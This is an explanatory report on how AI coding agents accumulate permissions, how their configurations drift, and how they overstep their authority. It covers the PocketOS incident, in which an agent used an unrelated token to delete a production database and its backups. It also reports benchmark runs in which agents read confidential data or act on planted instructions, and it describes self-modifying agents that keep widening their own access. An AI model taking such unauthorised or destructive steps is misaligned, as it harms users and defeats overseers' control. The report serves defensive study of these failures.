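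Users can also store permission without writing a rule. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at least once either used the setting that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash.

When Claude Code's automatic check is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The rules stay in the settings file, however, and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. For example, a programmer might write a broad rule in June, move to the automatic check in August, and switch back to manual approval in December to be more careful with some delicate work. The forgotten rule would then let most commands run without a prompt, and the automatic check would no longer be on to stop them.

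### What eight coding agents remember

Zhang and colleagues examined the software of eight coding agents in September 2026 to see what each stores when a user approves an action. Goose, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode turn approvals into allow-rules of different scope. If a user approves one shell command in Goose, the stored rule covers the whole tool. In Gemini CLI, it covers other commands that use the same program. Codex matches the opening words of the command, while OpenCode matches the exact command and keeps the approval within the project.

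The other four agents don't build up reusable approvals in the same way. Cline and Continue use settings to determine what the agent may do, and OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation. Aider's stored rules block actions instead of allowing them.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how quickly ordinary work widens access in the four agents with allow-rules. They built up a history of approvals using harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and then checked which actions from other tasks would run without a prompt. Their measure covers only actions that the agent would not run without asking when it has no stored approvals (*G*₀). It is the probability that the agent runs such an action without asking under *G*ₕ, the set of approvals stored after *h* tasks.

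The table gives the result after 64 tasks, along with what it would mean for 50 actions that all needed approval at first.

| Agent | What a stored approval covers | Share that passes silently | Out of 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 1.00 | 50 |
| Gemini CLI | Commands using the same program | 0.84 | 42 |
| Codex | Commands with the same opening words | 0.12 | 6 |
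| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 0.11 | 5 or 6 |

Goose let all 50 through after a single task. Gemini CLI let 6 through after one task and 22 after two, so most of the growth came early. A person who uses either agent for a week may have lost most of the protection that approval prompts offer, while remembering only a few reasonable approvals.

Codex and OpenCode ended with almost the same figures, even though OpenCode's rules are narrower. The amount of access that builds up therefore depends on both how broadly the agent applies an approval and how often later work repeats earlier commands. A programmer who spends a year on one project may repeat commands more often than Terminal-Bench's varied tasks do, which would raise the figures for both agents.

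The measurement describes users whose agents keep their approvals, so someone whose approvals each cover a single action would not build up access. It also concerns the software that checks permissions rather than the language model, so a safer model would not remove any stored rules. Zhang and colleagues found that retained approvals make injected instructions more damaging, because actions that would have waited for a person's approval go ahead without it.

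Deployers can't always prevent permission accumulation by refusing to store approvals. An agent scheduled to compile a report at three in the morning has nobody to ask for approval, so it needs standing permission to reach its tools and data.

### Agents that add to their own access

Some agents can install plugins, connect to new MCP servers or write new tools for themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) describes a "capability ratchet" in agents that modify themselves to perform better. Once a new tool proves useful, the agent keeps it in all its later versions. Removing a tool that the agent no longer needs rarely improves its results, so self-modification has little tendency to reduce the agent's access.

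This is an extreme form of the imbalance that administrators face, except that no person has to notice either the missing access or the addition. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts it with operators gradually changing an agent's tools. If an agent can extend itself, the system may check its permissions against one configuration and then receive the next request from an agent that can do considerably more.

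The paper suggests tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its system prompt, model, list of tools and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone reauthorised the agent. This would stop permissions from accumulating, but an agent's memory may change in every conversation, so a strict version would need constant reauthorisation. A looser version would have to distinguish important changes in the text from trivial ones, which is difficult to automate.

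Removing an addition also may not undo its effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) gives the example of a file that describes an agent's character. A person can restore the old file after an unwanted change, but the agent may keep memories it formed while following the new one, and these can continue to shape its behaviour. *Layered Mutability* concludes that the deepest layer that keeps changing should determine how often people review the agent. If memory changes daily, a monthly review of the instruction file will miss many important changes.

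### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database those companies depended on, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which is separate from the live service, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do so, it searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nothing in Railway's process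 warned that it could also delete live data. (Why an agent takes a step like this is a separate question from why the token allowed it.)

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume. Crane could find no usable backup less than three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data from its own copies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane.

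Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited to particular operations, environments or resources, which made every token "effectively root", meaning that it gave full control. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four levels of access. Crane had the broadest kind, an account token, which reaches everything in the account. A workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment within it. The fourth level lets third-party applications act for a user with specific permissions.

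Abdelwahab acknowledges that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option produced a token with more access than the work required. Cooper emphasized the customer's role more, telling ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib reports no reply from either.

Narrower tokens evidently existed, so Crane was wrong to call every token root. But the three levels of ordinary token differ in how much of an account they can access, and Abdelwahab does not describe one that can only manage domains. A token limited to PocketOS's live environment might have been able to both manage its domains and delete its database. Choosing the narrowest level would therefore have protected other projects but might not have protected this database.

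PocketOS is only partly a case of accumulation, because the token was too broad on the day Crane made it. Accumulation does explain why the token was still valid when the agent found it. Railway calls it "long-lived", and nobody had a reason to think about it as long as the domains worked. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for apparently keeping one with its code.

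Railway's assumptions had become outdated too. Its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that scripts and automated releases had relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request. A programmer who writes such a script decides beforehand what it will delete, whereas an agent may decide during the task.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the interface could now also be undone for 48 hours. This undo period would have spared PocketOS most of the damage, even with the same token. Railway also directs customers to its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which workspaces and projects an agent can reach. Neither measure withdraws the long-lived tokens that other customers may have forgotten on their machines.

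### What each remedy costs

Every remedy for accumulation makes people grant some permissions again, so choosing one means balancing safety against convenience. By Zhang and colleagues' measurements, after 64 tasks a Goose user would see no prompts for the 50 actions in the example, while a Gemini CLI user would see 8 and a Codex or OpenCode user about 44. Narrower matching preserves protection by keeping most of the prompts, but too many prompts lead to approval fatigue.

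Zhang and colleagues compared narrower matching with other approaches on 508 cases from AgentDojo, a test of how agents handle planted instructions. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, each with approvals from 64 earlier tasks. Llama and Claude almost never carried out a harmful instruction under any approach. The table gives the range for the other four models.

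| What a stored approval covers | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| A limited set of resources | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| One exact resource | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| What a policy written for the current task allows | 0% to 0.9% |
| The current task only | 0% |

Limiting an approval to a set of resources, rather than granting it for a whole tool, removes most of the risk, so it is worthwhile if it adds few prompts. Even a rule that matches only the exact action approved leaves some risk because it doesn't record the circumstances of the approval. For example, a user may approve a command that runs a project's tests after reading the test file. If the file has changed by the following month, the same command will do something different. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the relevant circumstances with the approval and asking again when they change, but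 they don't settle how to identify which circumstances are relevant.

When permissions expire automatically, a mistake can last only so long, and nobody has to judge which grants have become unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that programs connected to GitHub can already use tokens that expire after one hour and work only for named projects and permissions. A program can request a new token automatically, so the user hardly notices. This is safer than leaving a permanent token in a file, as long as the agent can't read the key the program uses to request new tokens.

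Expiry creates more work when a person has to renew each grant. Suppose the agent that receives three grants a week has a lasting need for one of each week's three. After a year, it needs to keep 52 grants, and renewing each one every four weeks means 13 renewals a week. The person approving them will probably stop reading them. Letting a grant expire only after four weeks without use avoids most of these renewals, but the annual report will fail every year until somebody restores its access, and misusing a grant will also keep it from expiring.

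Withdrawing a token may also fail to stop work that has already begun. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Its operator then cancels the task and revokes the token, and the program closes, but another program can still pick up the job and complete the reservation. In the paper's tests, cancelling the task or retiring the authority at its source did not stop such late actions unless they were also blocked at the receiving service. Deployers who rely on expiry should therefore find out whether each service checks permission when it acts or only when it accepts a job.

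Permission that expires when a task ends matches the agent's need more closely than permission that expires on a set date. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. In one example, an agent adding a time limit to a piece of software starts with access to one code file and its test, then requests a second file that the change affects. Portico grants the request because the task's written contract allows it, and withdraws access to the second file once the tests pass. It refuses access to an unrelated notes file throughout.

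Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agent completed its tasks equally often under both. When it later tried to reuse access it no longer needed, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. Portico's rules determine this outcome, so the test confirms that the program works as designed but does not measure how often agents would misuse old access.

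Portico's main drawback is that somebody must write a contract defining what the task may require and what counts as finishing each part. Writing one may be worthwhile for a job an agent repeats every day, but for a single request it could take longer than the job itself. Portico can also control only the actions that pass through it.

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that avoids some of this work by deriving a policy from the user's request. During the task, the system can remove permissions without asking but needs approval to add any. Formally, an automatic change must satisfy *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows and *P*′ is the new policy. When Zhang and colleagues tested this system as the task policy in the table, at most 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

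A stricter system in the same benchmark stopped all the attacks by limiting every approval to the current task. But a programmer using it would have to approve the same test command again in each new task. No people took part in the benchmark, so it can't show whether they would tolerate the repeated requests or approve them without reading them.

Another approach is to cap how far access can grow rather than try to keep it minimal. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user set a maximum, *B*, when first authorising an agent. At any time, the agent's active permissions are those that the system proposes, *P*, and that also fall within *B* (*P* ∩ *B*). These permissions can shrink freely and can grow when the agent meets set conditions, such as passing tests, but only the user can raise *B*. The user keeps this control because an agent may produce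 its own evidence of good performance, and that evidence should not unlock unlimited access.

Their design also lists the changes that leave the user's authorisation valid. It might stay valid when the agent forms a new memory, for example, but not when somebody adds a network tool. After any other change, the system suspends the authorisation, even if the agent is still below its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if, among other conditions, the monitor detects every protected action, assesses its effects correctly and is outside the agent's control.

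A ceiling on permissions interrupts people less than the other remedies if they set it well. If it is too low, the agent can't finish its work or has to keep asking for more. If it is too high, permissions can accumulate for months without reaching it. A ceiling works better for limits that rarely change, such as never deleting backups, than for everyday decisions about files and commands.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* combines a ceiling with short leases and a budget for additional access. It also proposes an experiment to test whether agents request less access when they can see how much of the budget each permission uses, or only when software enforces the budget. If showing agents this information were enough, developers could reduce access without adding prompts.

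Until someone measures how these remedies affect people's work, a deployer can choose among them based on how often an agent needs the access and whether its mistakes are reversible. A company that changes its web domains twice a year can create a one-hour token for each change with almost no inconvenience. A programmer whose agent runs the same tests fifty times a day needs a stored approval, but it can be limited to the test command. Deleting a live database is hard to undo, so the agent can ask a person every time. Such deletions are rare, so the requests cause little disruption and the person can read each one.

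## Configuration drift and what "configuration entropy" measures

A forgotten permission is an example of a setting that still takes effect although nobody would choose it today. A system's configuration includes its permissions, software versions, network addresses and anything else that people can set without rewriting the program. Configuration drift is any departure from the reviewed settings, so unlike permission accumulation, it can make a system stricter as well as looser. For example, an administrator causes drift by blocking an address by hand without recording the change.

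### How identical servers become different

Administrators ran into configuration drift when they had to keep large numbers of servers alike. *Configuration Drift* (Morris, 2012) describes how servers that start out the same grow increasingly different as people change and update them by hand.

Many organisations now describe the intended state of their servers in files and use software to set up the servers to match them, a practice called infrastructure as code. Running servers still depart from the files. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift, notes that a bug during set-up can leave a setting missing without an error message, and that automatic scaling or an emergency repair can change settings later.

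Engineers often have good reasons to bypass the files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) lists emergency changes, experiments with performance settings and temporary logging, based on interviews with a major cloud provider. Drift occurs when nobody copies the change back into the files afterwards. If a server then fails and software rebuilds it from those files, the new server lacks the emergency change.

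Updates cause drift when they reach only some machines. In IBM's example, a connection problem leaves one server unchanged while the others receive a new setting. Machines built at different times can also differ, even if administrators follow the same instructions. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) reports that machines built correctly from a list of software packages could not be rebuilt from the same list a few weeks later, because the public servers supplying the packages had moved to newer versions. The paper recommends specifying the exact version of each package.

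*Demo* (2026), which presents a drift-detection tool called tfdrift, cites industry data indicating that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. Many of these configuration changes are harmless, and administrators who receive a long, unsorted list may stop reading it, as programmers do with approval prompts. On test systems in Amazon's cloud, tfdrift's sorting rules cut alerts by 73% while keeping 94% of the security coverage.

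### Divergence, convergence and congruence

Traugott and Brown distinguish three ways of managing computers. Under divergence, machines drift away from any intended state. Under convergence, administrators or their tools keep moving machines towards an intended state. Under congruence, every machine's disk fully matches a complete description of its intended contents, excluding user data and logs.

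They suggest asking an organisation how it would rebuild its oldest and most complicated machine. If it could repeat years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended and with backups needed only for user data, it is probably congruent. If staff can say they manage a few hundred files on each machine, it is probably convergent. A divergent organisation changes its running machines differently from its new ones.

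A convergent tool works from a declared configuration, a list of the settings a machine should have. It compares the machine with the list, corrects any differences and repeats the check later. At the solicitor's firm, such a tool would have switched the filter for outside mail back on after the administrator forgot, but only if the filter was on the list. Morris points out that these lists usually have large gaps, because they take time to write and most teams cover only the most important settings.

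Replacing machines avoids this weakness. Administrators delete a server and build a new one from the declared configuration instead of repairing the old one, which also removes changes that nobody thought to check for. Morris notes that replacement can make small changes more laborious, and recommends combining frequent rebuilding with repeated correction.

Traugott and Brown prefer to keep a journal of every change and replay it in the same order on each machine. Order matters because one change can affect how the next one works. Eight changes can happen in 40,320 orders, so testing all of them at an hour each would take 4.6 years. Testing one order and repeating it everywhere takes much less time. Traugott and Brown promote a tool that works this way, so they had an interest in this conclusion, and they acknowledge that they have not proved it mathematically.

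### Errors that cause no error message

Matching the declared configuration doesn't help if the declaration is wrong. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed 823 configuration errors reported in MySQL, Nginx and other widely used software. Misunderstanding what a setting does caused 353 of them (42.89%), and the software gave no error message in 317 of those cases. Upgrades also caused errors because they add settings, retire old ones and change how users must write them, so a configuration file can become wrong without anyone editing it.

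The study includes only problems that somebody noticed, reported and solved by changing a setting. Someone who doesn't know that their database accepts connections from strangers has no reason to ask for help, so the study probably undercounts errors that cause no obvious symptoms. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration problems made up 27% of technical support cases at a major US storage company, but that figure also leaves out problems that customers didn't notice.

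### Entropy as a measurement

Morris blames configuration drift partly on "general entropy". In everyday language, entropy means a tendency towards disorder, and Morris doesn't use the word to measure anything. Entropy also has an exact meaning, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication.

Suppose a company manages a fleet of 100 agent installations. Somebody sorts them by configuration and writes *p*ᵢ for the share that has configuration *i*. The Shannon entropy of the fleet, in bits, is

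*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Configuration entropy measures how uncertain a person would be about the configuration of an installation picked at random. If 100 installations are all identical, the entropy is 0. If 70 have one configuration, 20 have another and 10 have a third, each configuration contributes −p log₂ p, where p is its share of the installations. The three terms are about 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.16 bits.

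In *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2013) use a method from ecology to convert entropy into an "effective number", the number of equally common variants that would have the same entropy. For an entropy of *H* bits, the effective number is 2 to the power *H*.

| 100 installations | Entropy in bits | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
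| Split 50/50 | 1 | 2 |
| Split 70/20/10 | 1.16 | 2.23 |
| All different | 6.64 | 100 |

The calculation doesn't account for what the configurations do. If all 100 installations run commands for strangers without asking for approval, the entropy is still 0. If the company then corrects 50 of them, the entropy rises to 1 bit even though the fleet is safer, and it returns to 0 when the company corrects the rest. Entropy also can't measure drift in a single agent, because a fleet of one always has an entropy of 0.

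Configuration entropy depends on which differences count. Using market shares from June 2013, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman calculated an effective number of 1.386 for desktop operating systems when they counted only Windows, Mac and Linux. When they counted each version separately, the effective number for the same computers was 3.971. The choice matters even more for agents that remember past conversations. If 100 installations count as different whenever their memories differ, they will soon all be different, and the entropy will stay at its maximum of 6.64 bits whatever happens to their permissions.

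People also disagree about whether high or low entropy is dangerous. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman worry about low diversity, because one attack can then work against most machines, whereas an administrator trying to prevent drift wants the machines to be alike. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that diversity doesn't necessarily improve security, because the result depends on how vulnerable each variant is, which entropy doesn't measure.

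"Configuration entropy" is only a figure of speech for drift unless somebody states which installations they counted, which settings had to match and what share of the installations had each configuration. With those details, a rise from 0 to 1.16 bits shows that the fleet is no longer uniform, and an administrator can use the same count to identify the 30 installations that differ from the majority.

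*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) proposes that "intelligence entropy" in agents grows exponentially, as *S*(*t*) = *S*₀*e*^(α*t*). Having an equation does not make this Shannon entropy, which could not grow exponentially for long over a fleet of fixed size. For 100 installations, Shannon entropy is at most 6.64 bits.

### Instructions, memory and skills

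An agent's configuration contains more than a server's usually does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies a deployment by its model and version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the period when the configuration was in force. Much of what guides the agent is also written in ordinary language.

*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) documents 4,738 public GitHub repositories that have at least one of eight kinds of configuration. Of these, 4,463 had context files, which contain written guidance that the agent loads in each session. Some had skills, which bundle instructions and other material for a particular kind of task. Only 101 had hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work and can block an action whatever the model decides. Most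 of these projects therefore guide their agents through text that a model has to interpret.

A comparison tool can show that somebody deleted a sentence from a context file, but not how the agent will behave without it. The wording may matter more than settings that firms examine closely. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that a firm "probably has not consciously made". It warns that a supplier's tests specify each task precisely, so a firm can learn little from them about an agent with a one-sentence job description.

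*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes configuration settings at the user, project and organisation levels. Two programmers with identical project files can therefore run the same agent under different rules, and an administrator who compares only those files will miss the difference.

Deployments also differ in memory. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* notes that an agent's context may end with a task or persist across users and channels, depending on how people deploy it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away over repeated interactions from its role or from what the user currently wants. The count shows that such drift occurs, but not how common it is among agents in general or how much of it memory causes.

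Some agents can edit their own instructions, as the OpenClaw agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment could. Traugott and Brown described a similar problem in servers that update themselves, where a tool that changes the machine may also change how the tool works. They proposed testing a sequence of changes and repeating it exactly. An agent that saves lessons from its conversations has no such sequence to repeat, because every user's conversations are different.

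Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, uses "definition drift" to mean changes to an agent's model, tools or instructions made after approval without a new review. Quadri's software looks for these changes by comparing digital fingerprints of the settings that affect policy, so it can find an edited instruction as easily as a new tool.

### The model behind the name

Most deployers call a model by name over the internet. If the supplier reassigns that name to a newer model, the deployer's files and any fingerprint of them stay the same, but the agent may interpret its instructions differently. If the deployer's threat model relied on tests of the old model, the configuration has drifted.

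In much the same way, Traugott and Brown's package lists failed to rebuild machines because part of the configuration was on somebody else's server. The remedy is also similar. A deployer can specify an exact model version, if the supplier offers one, and test the next version before switching. If the supplier later withdraws the old version, this only postpones the change, but it gives the deployer time to prepare.

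Even a careful tester may not know which model an agent used. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran four coding agents in October 2026. Codex CLI used its default model, gpt-6.1-sol, instead of the one Dhuri had registered for the test, because the command did not specify a model. Gemini CLI recorded two model names in each of 62 steps. OpenCode was given the name of a DeepSeek model, but Dhuri could not establish which model that name referred to that day. None of this shows a supplier replacing a model without notice, but a deployer who can't tell which model is running is unlikely to notice when it changes.

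Two deployments with the same settings can behave differently because they have different memories or because the same model name refers to a different model in each. Even a single deployment may give different answers to the same request, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

### Configuration files that nobody revises

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 58.45% had exactly one commit (a recorded change), so they had no recorded revisions after being added.

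The agent files' young age may explain some of this apparent neglect. Their median age was 4 months, compared with 17 months for GitHub Actions workflows in the same collection. To adjust for age, Madatha calculated commits per month and found a median of 0.4 for agent files and 0.6 for workflows. Among files added since the start of 2024, the medians were 0.4 and 0.75.

This method inflates the commit rate of young files because it counts the commit that created them. A file that nobody has revised averages 0.25 commits a month after 4 months but about 0.06 after 17. Age therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, and workflows may need more frequent edits for other reasons, such as new versions of the components they use.

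An unchanged file may be stable or neglected. An instruction to run the tests before saving work can remain correct for years, but an instruction to use a particular test command becomes wrong when the project replaces that command. Counting commits can't distinguish these cases, so somebody would have to compare each file with the project around it.

Madatha also found explicit permissions in only 31 of the 6,145 files, about 0.5%, compared with 33% of workflows. This is weak evidence that agents run without limits. The search program produced 37 matches, of which 6 were wrong, and it may have missed permissions in unfamiliar formats. Many of the files contain written guidance and were never meant to hold permissions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) adds that some developers keep agent settings in a separate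 repository, where a search of the project would miss them.

Madatha, who proposes a tool for managing such files, is more confident in the finding that about 10% of the configuration files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, after an adjustment for official copies of whole projects. This count combines agent files with ordinary workflows, so it doesn't show how often people copy agent instructions. Copying also lowers entropy, even when the original contains a mistake.

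### A rules file and an enforced gate

Dhuri mainly wanted to find out whether a written rules file restrains a coding agent. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode) faced four situations in which they might do something forbidden: a blocked service with an unauthorised alternative, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a recommendation to install an invented software package. Dhuri switched off the agents' approval prompts. In the first three situations, a gate between the agent and the service refused forbidden requests, whatever the agent had read.

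Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all of these attempts, and the gate blocked every one. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of another 45 runs, where agents had a neutral file and no gate. The service refused them in 3 of those 7 runs.

These results don't show whether the rules file prevented anything. Because of a script error, Dhuri never ran the three gated situations with the rules file but without the gate, and the difference between three attempts and two could easily be chance. The rules file may have had some effect on OpenCode, since an access token that OpenCode had found reached the service in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it. But in one of the runs with the file, OpenCode sent a found token to the destructive route and the gate blocked it.

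The gate's perfect record is unsurprising because Dhuri had listed the forbidden requests beforehand. The gate would have allowed a harmful request that was not on the list. For listed requests, though, its decision did not depend on how a model interpreted a sentence.

The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary programming tasks. Codex CLI's average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required a special key for operations that a user might repeat by accident, and another required the agents to do exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI added the key where the tasks had not specified it, which made the hidden tests fail. Dhuri considers this a defensible reading of the rules. Each combination ran only once, so Codex CLI might not do this every time.

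If a company gave all four agents this file, their instructions would be identical. Comparing the files would show no drift, even though one agent was doing something the others were not.

### Restoring a state that nobody can fully test

Much of IT practice works for agents with little change. A deployer can declare the model version, tools, permissions and instruction files, compare the running agent with that declaration, and correct any differences. Dutta and Moharir suggest that a versioned record of an agent's authority can also help after an incident by showing whether the agent was authorized to take the harmful action.

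Rebuilding transfers less well to agents because an agent's memory is both user data and configuration. Traugott and Brown could leave user data out of a machine's description and restore it from a backup. Deleting an agent's memory removes a planted instruction, but also everything useful the agent has learned about its user. Restoring the memory may bring the planted instruction back.

IT practice also depends on having a good state to return to. Traugott and Brown defined congruence by what is on the disk because administrators can describe a disk completely but can't test a machine's behaviour on every possible input. Ordinary software can't be tested on every input either, but many of its settings have a narrow, predictable effect. A database that accepts only local connections will refuse a remote one however the request is worded, whereas an agent with a written instruction to ignore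 strangers may ignore one stranger's email and obey the next. Restoring the agent's reviewed configuration brings back the state that passed the tests, which may still fail on an email nobody tried.

Drift detection therefore helps deployers most when their important limits are in settings that software enforces, because correcting those settings has a predictable effect. For behavior that depends on the model's interpretation, deployers can keep a fixed set of test tasks, some with planted instructions. They would need to repeat each task several times to allow for chance, and run the whole set on a schedule and after their own updates. If the agent used to refuse a planted instruction and now regularly follows it, while every local file is unchanged, the deployer has good reason to ask the supplier whether the model has changed.

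## When the agent itself goes beyond its authority

An agent can exceed its authority even if its settings are unchanged since its deployer reviewed them and nobody has planted an instruction. This happens during a task, often within minutes, whereas people usually change a deployment over weeks or months. Comparing the agent's configuration before and after the task would show no difference.

Accumulated access and overstepping are linked because designers assume that an agent will use its access only for its task. Surplus access does no harm while that assumption holds. PocketOS's overly broad token, for example, caused no trouble until an agent used it to get around a mismatched credential. Stored approvals make such a step easier because they remove the prompt at which a person could have refused. An agent that has accumulated more access can also do more damage in a single overstep.

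An agent's access can also exceed its authority. If a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails to delete, the agent still needs to open the mailbox, and the credential that opens it often allows deletion too.

### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents take useful but unauthorised steps, which it calls "authorization drift". Its Authorization Drift Benchmark, released in November 2026, contains 648 tasks in simulated environments. An agent can finish each task by a permitted path, but each task also offers a tempting shortcut or extra step.

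In one task, a user wanted the marketing team to receive a summary of a quarterly financial report. One agent read the report, emailed the summary and stopped. Another noticed a reference to an upcoming board meeting, opened the confidential board minutes, and added the next quarter's budget plans to the email.

The researchers ran 13 models on the benchmark and evaluated 25,207 runs. The table shows six of the models.

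| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most capable models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models) overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Weaker models overstepped less, partly because they did less overall. Llama-4-Maverick almost never overstepped, but it failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Ministral-3-14B, a model of middling ability, had the highest share of runs that succeeded without overstepping. Ability can't fully explain the differences, because the six strongest models all completed 90% to 93% of the tasks, yet their overstepping rates differed by 17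 percentage points.

The high rates would mean little if the tasks could not be finished without overstepping, so Cao and colleagues looked at up to 32 runs of each task by eight models. Of the 644 tasks they could analyse, 555 (86.18%) had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping. No model finished 54 of the others, and models finished the remaining 35 only by overstepping. One clean run in 32 is a lenient standard. The average task had a clean success in about a third of its runs. A human reviewer inspected 20 tasks and judged the permitted path fully sound in only 14.

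The researchers built temptation into every task, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use. The simulated tools return details that make an unauthorised next step look natural, such as the mention of the board meeting. A task also passed an automated check only if an agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. The researchers revised tasks that failed, and people reviewed those that kept failing. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest rate, was one of the two models used in these trials, so the selection may have exaggerated its rate in particular.

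Where an agent's authority ends is also debatable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios and marked which actions went too far, often relying on professional norms that the user's request doesn't mention. Most people would agree that asking an agent to write a summary for the marketing team doesn't authorize it to read board minutes. They might disagree about an agent that checks a customer's history before drafting an email to that customer, which the benchmark can also count as overstepping.

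Agents most often overstepped by collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. When they expanded the task or continued after it should have ended, they tended to do so in the second half. Limiting what an agent may read at the start would therefore fail to prevent much of what goes wrong later.

Making agents plan before they act did not solve the problem. With a planning framework, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but among runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

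### Pressures taken from real cases

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which is based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what a user had asked for. The researchers turned these into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent, then ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses.

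Agents overstepped in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The rate was 15.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 19.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23.7% for GLM 5.3. The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That holds only for tasks like these, each of which pressures the agent at a point where a real agent has gone wrong or plausibly could. The sandbox was also designed to leave the forbidden action possible, so the rate measures how often agents overstep when nothing blocks them.

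The 19.2% includes attacks, since 118 of the tasks contain a planted instruction or a forged approval. But agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a permitted method that takes longer. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. A deployer who tests an agent only with planted instructions would miss the situations in which it oversteps more often.

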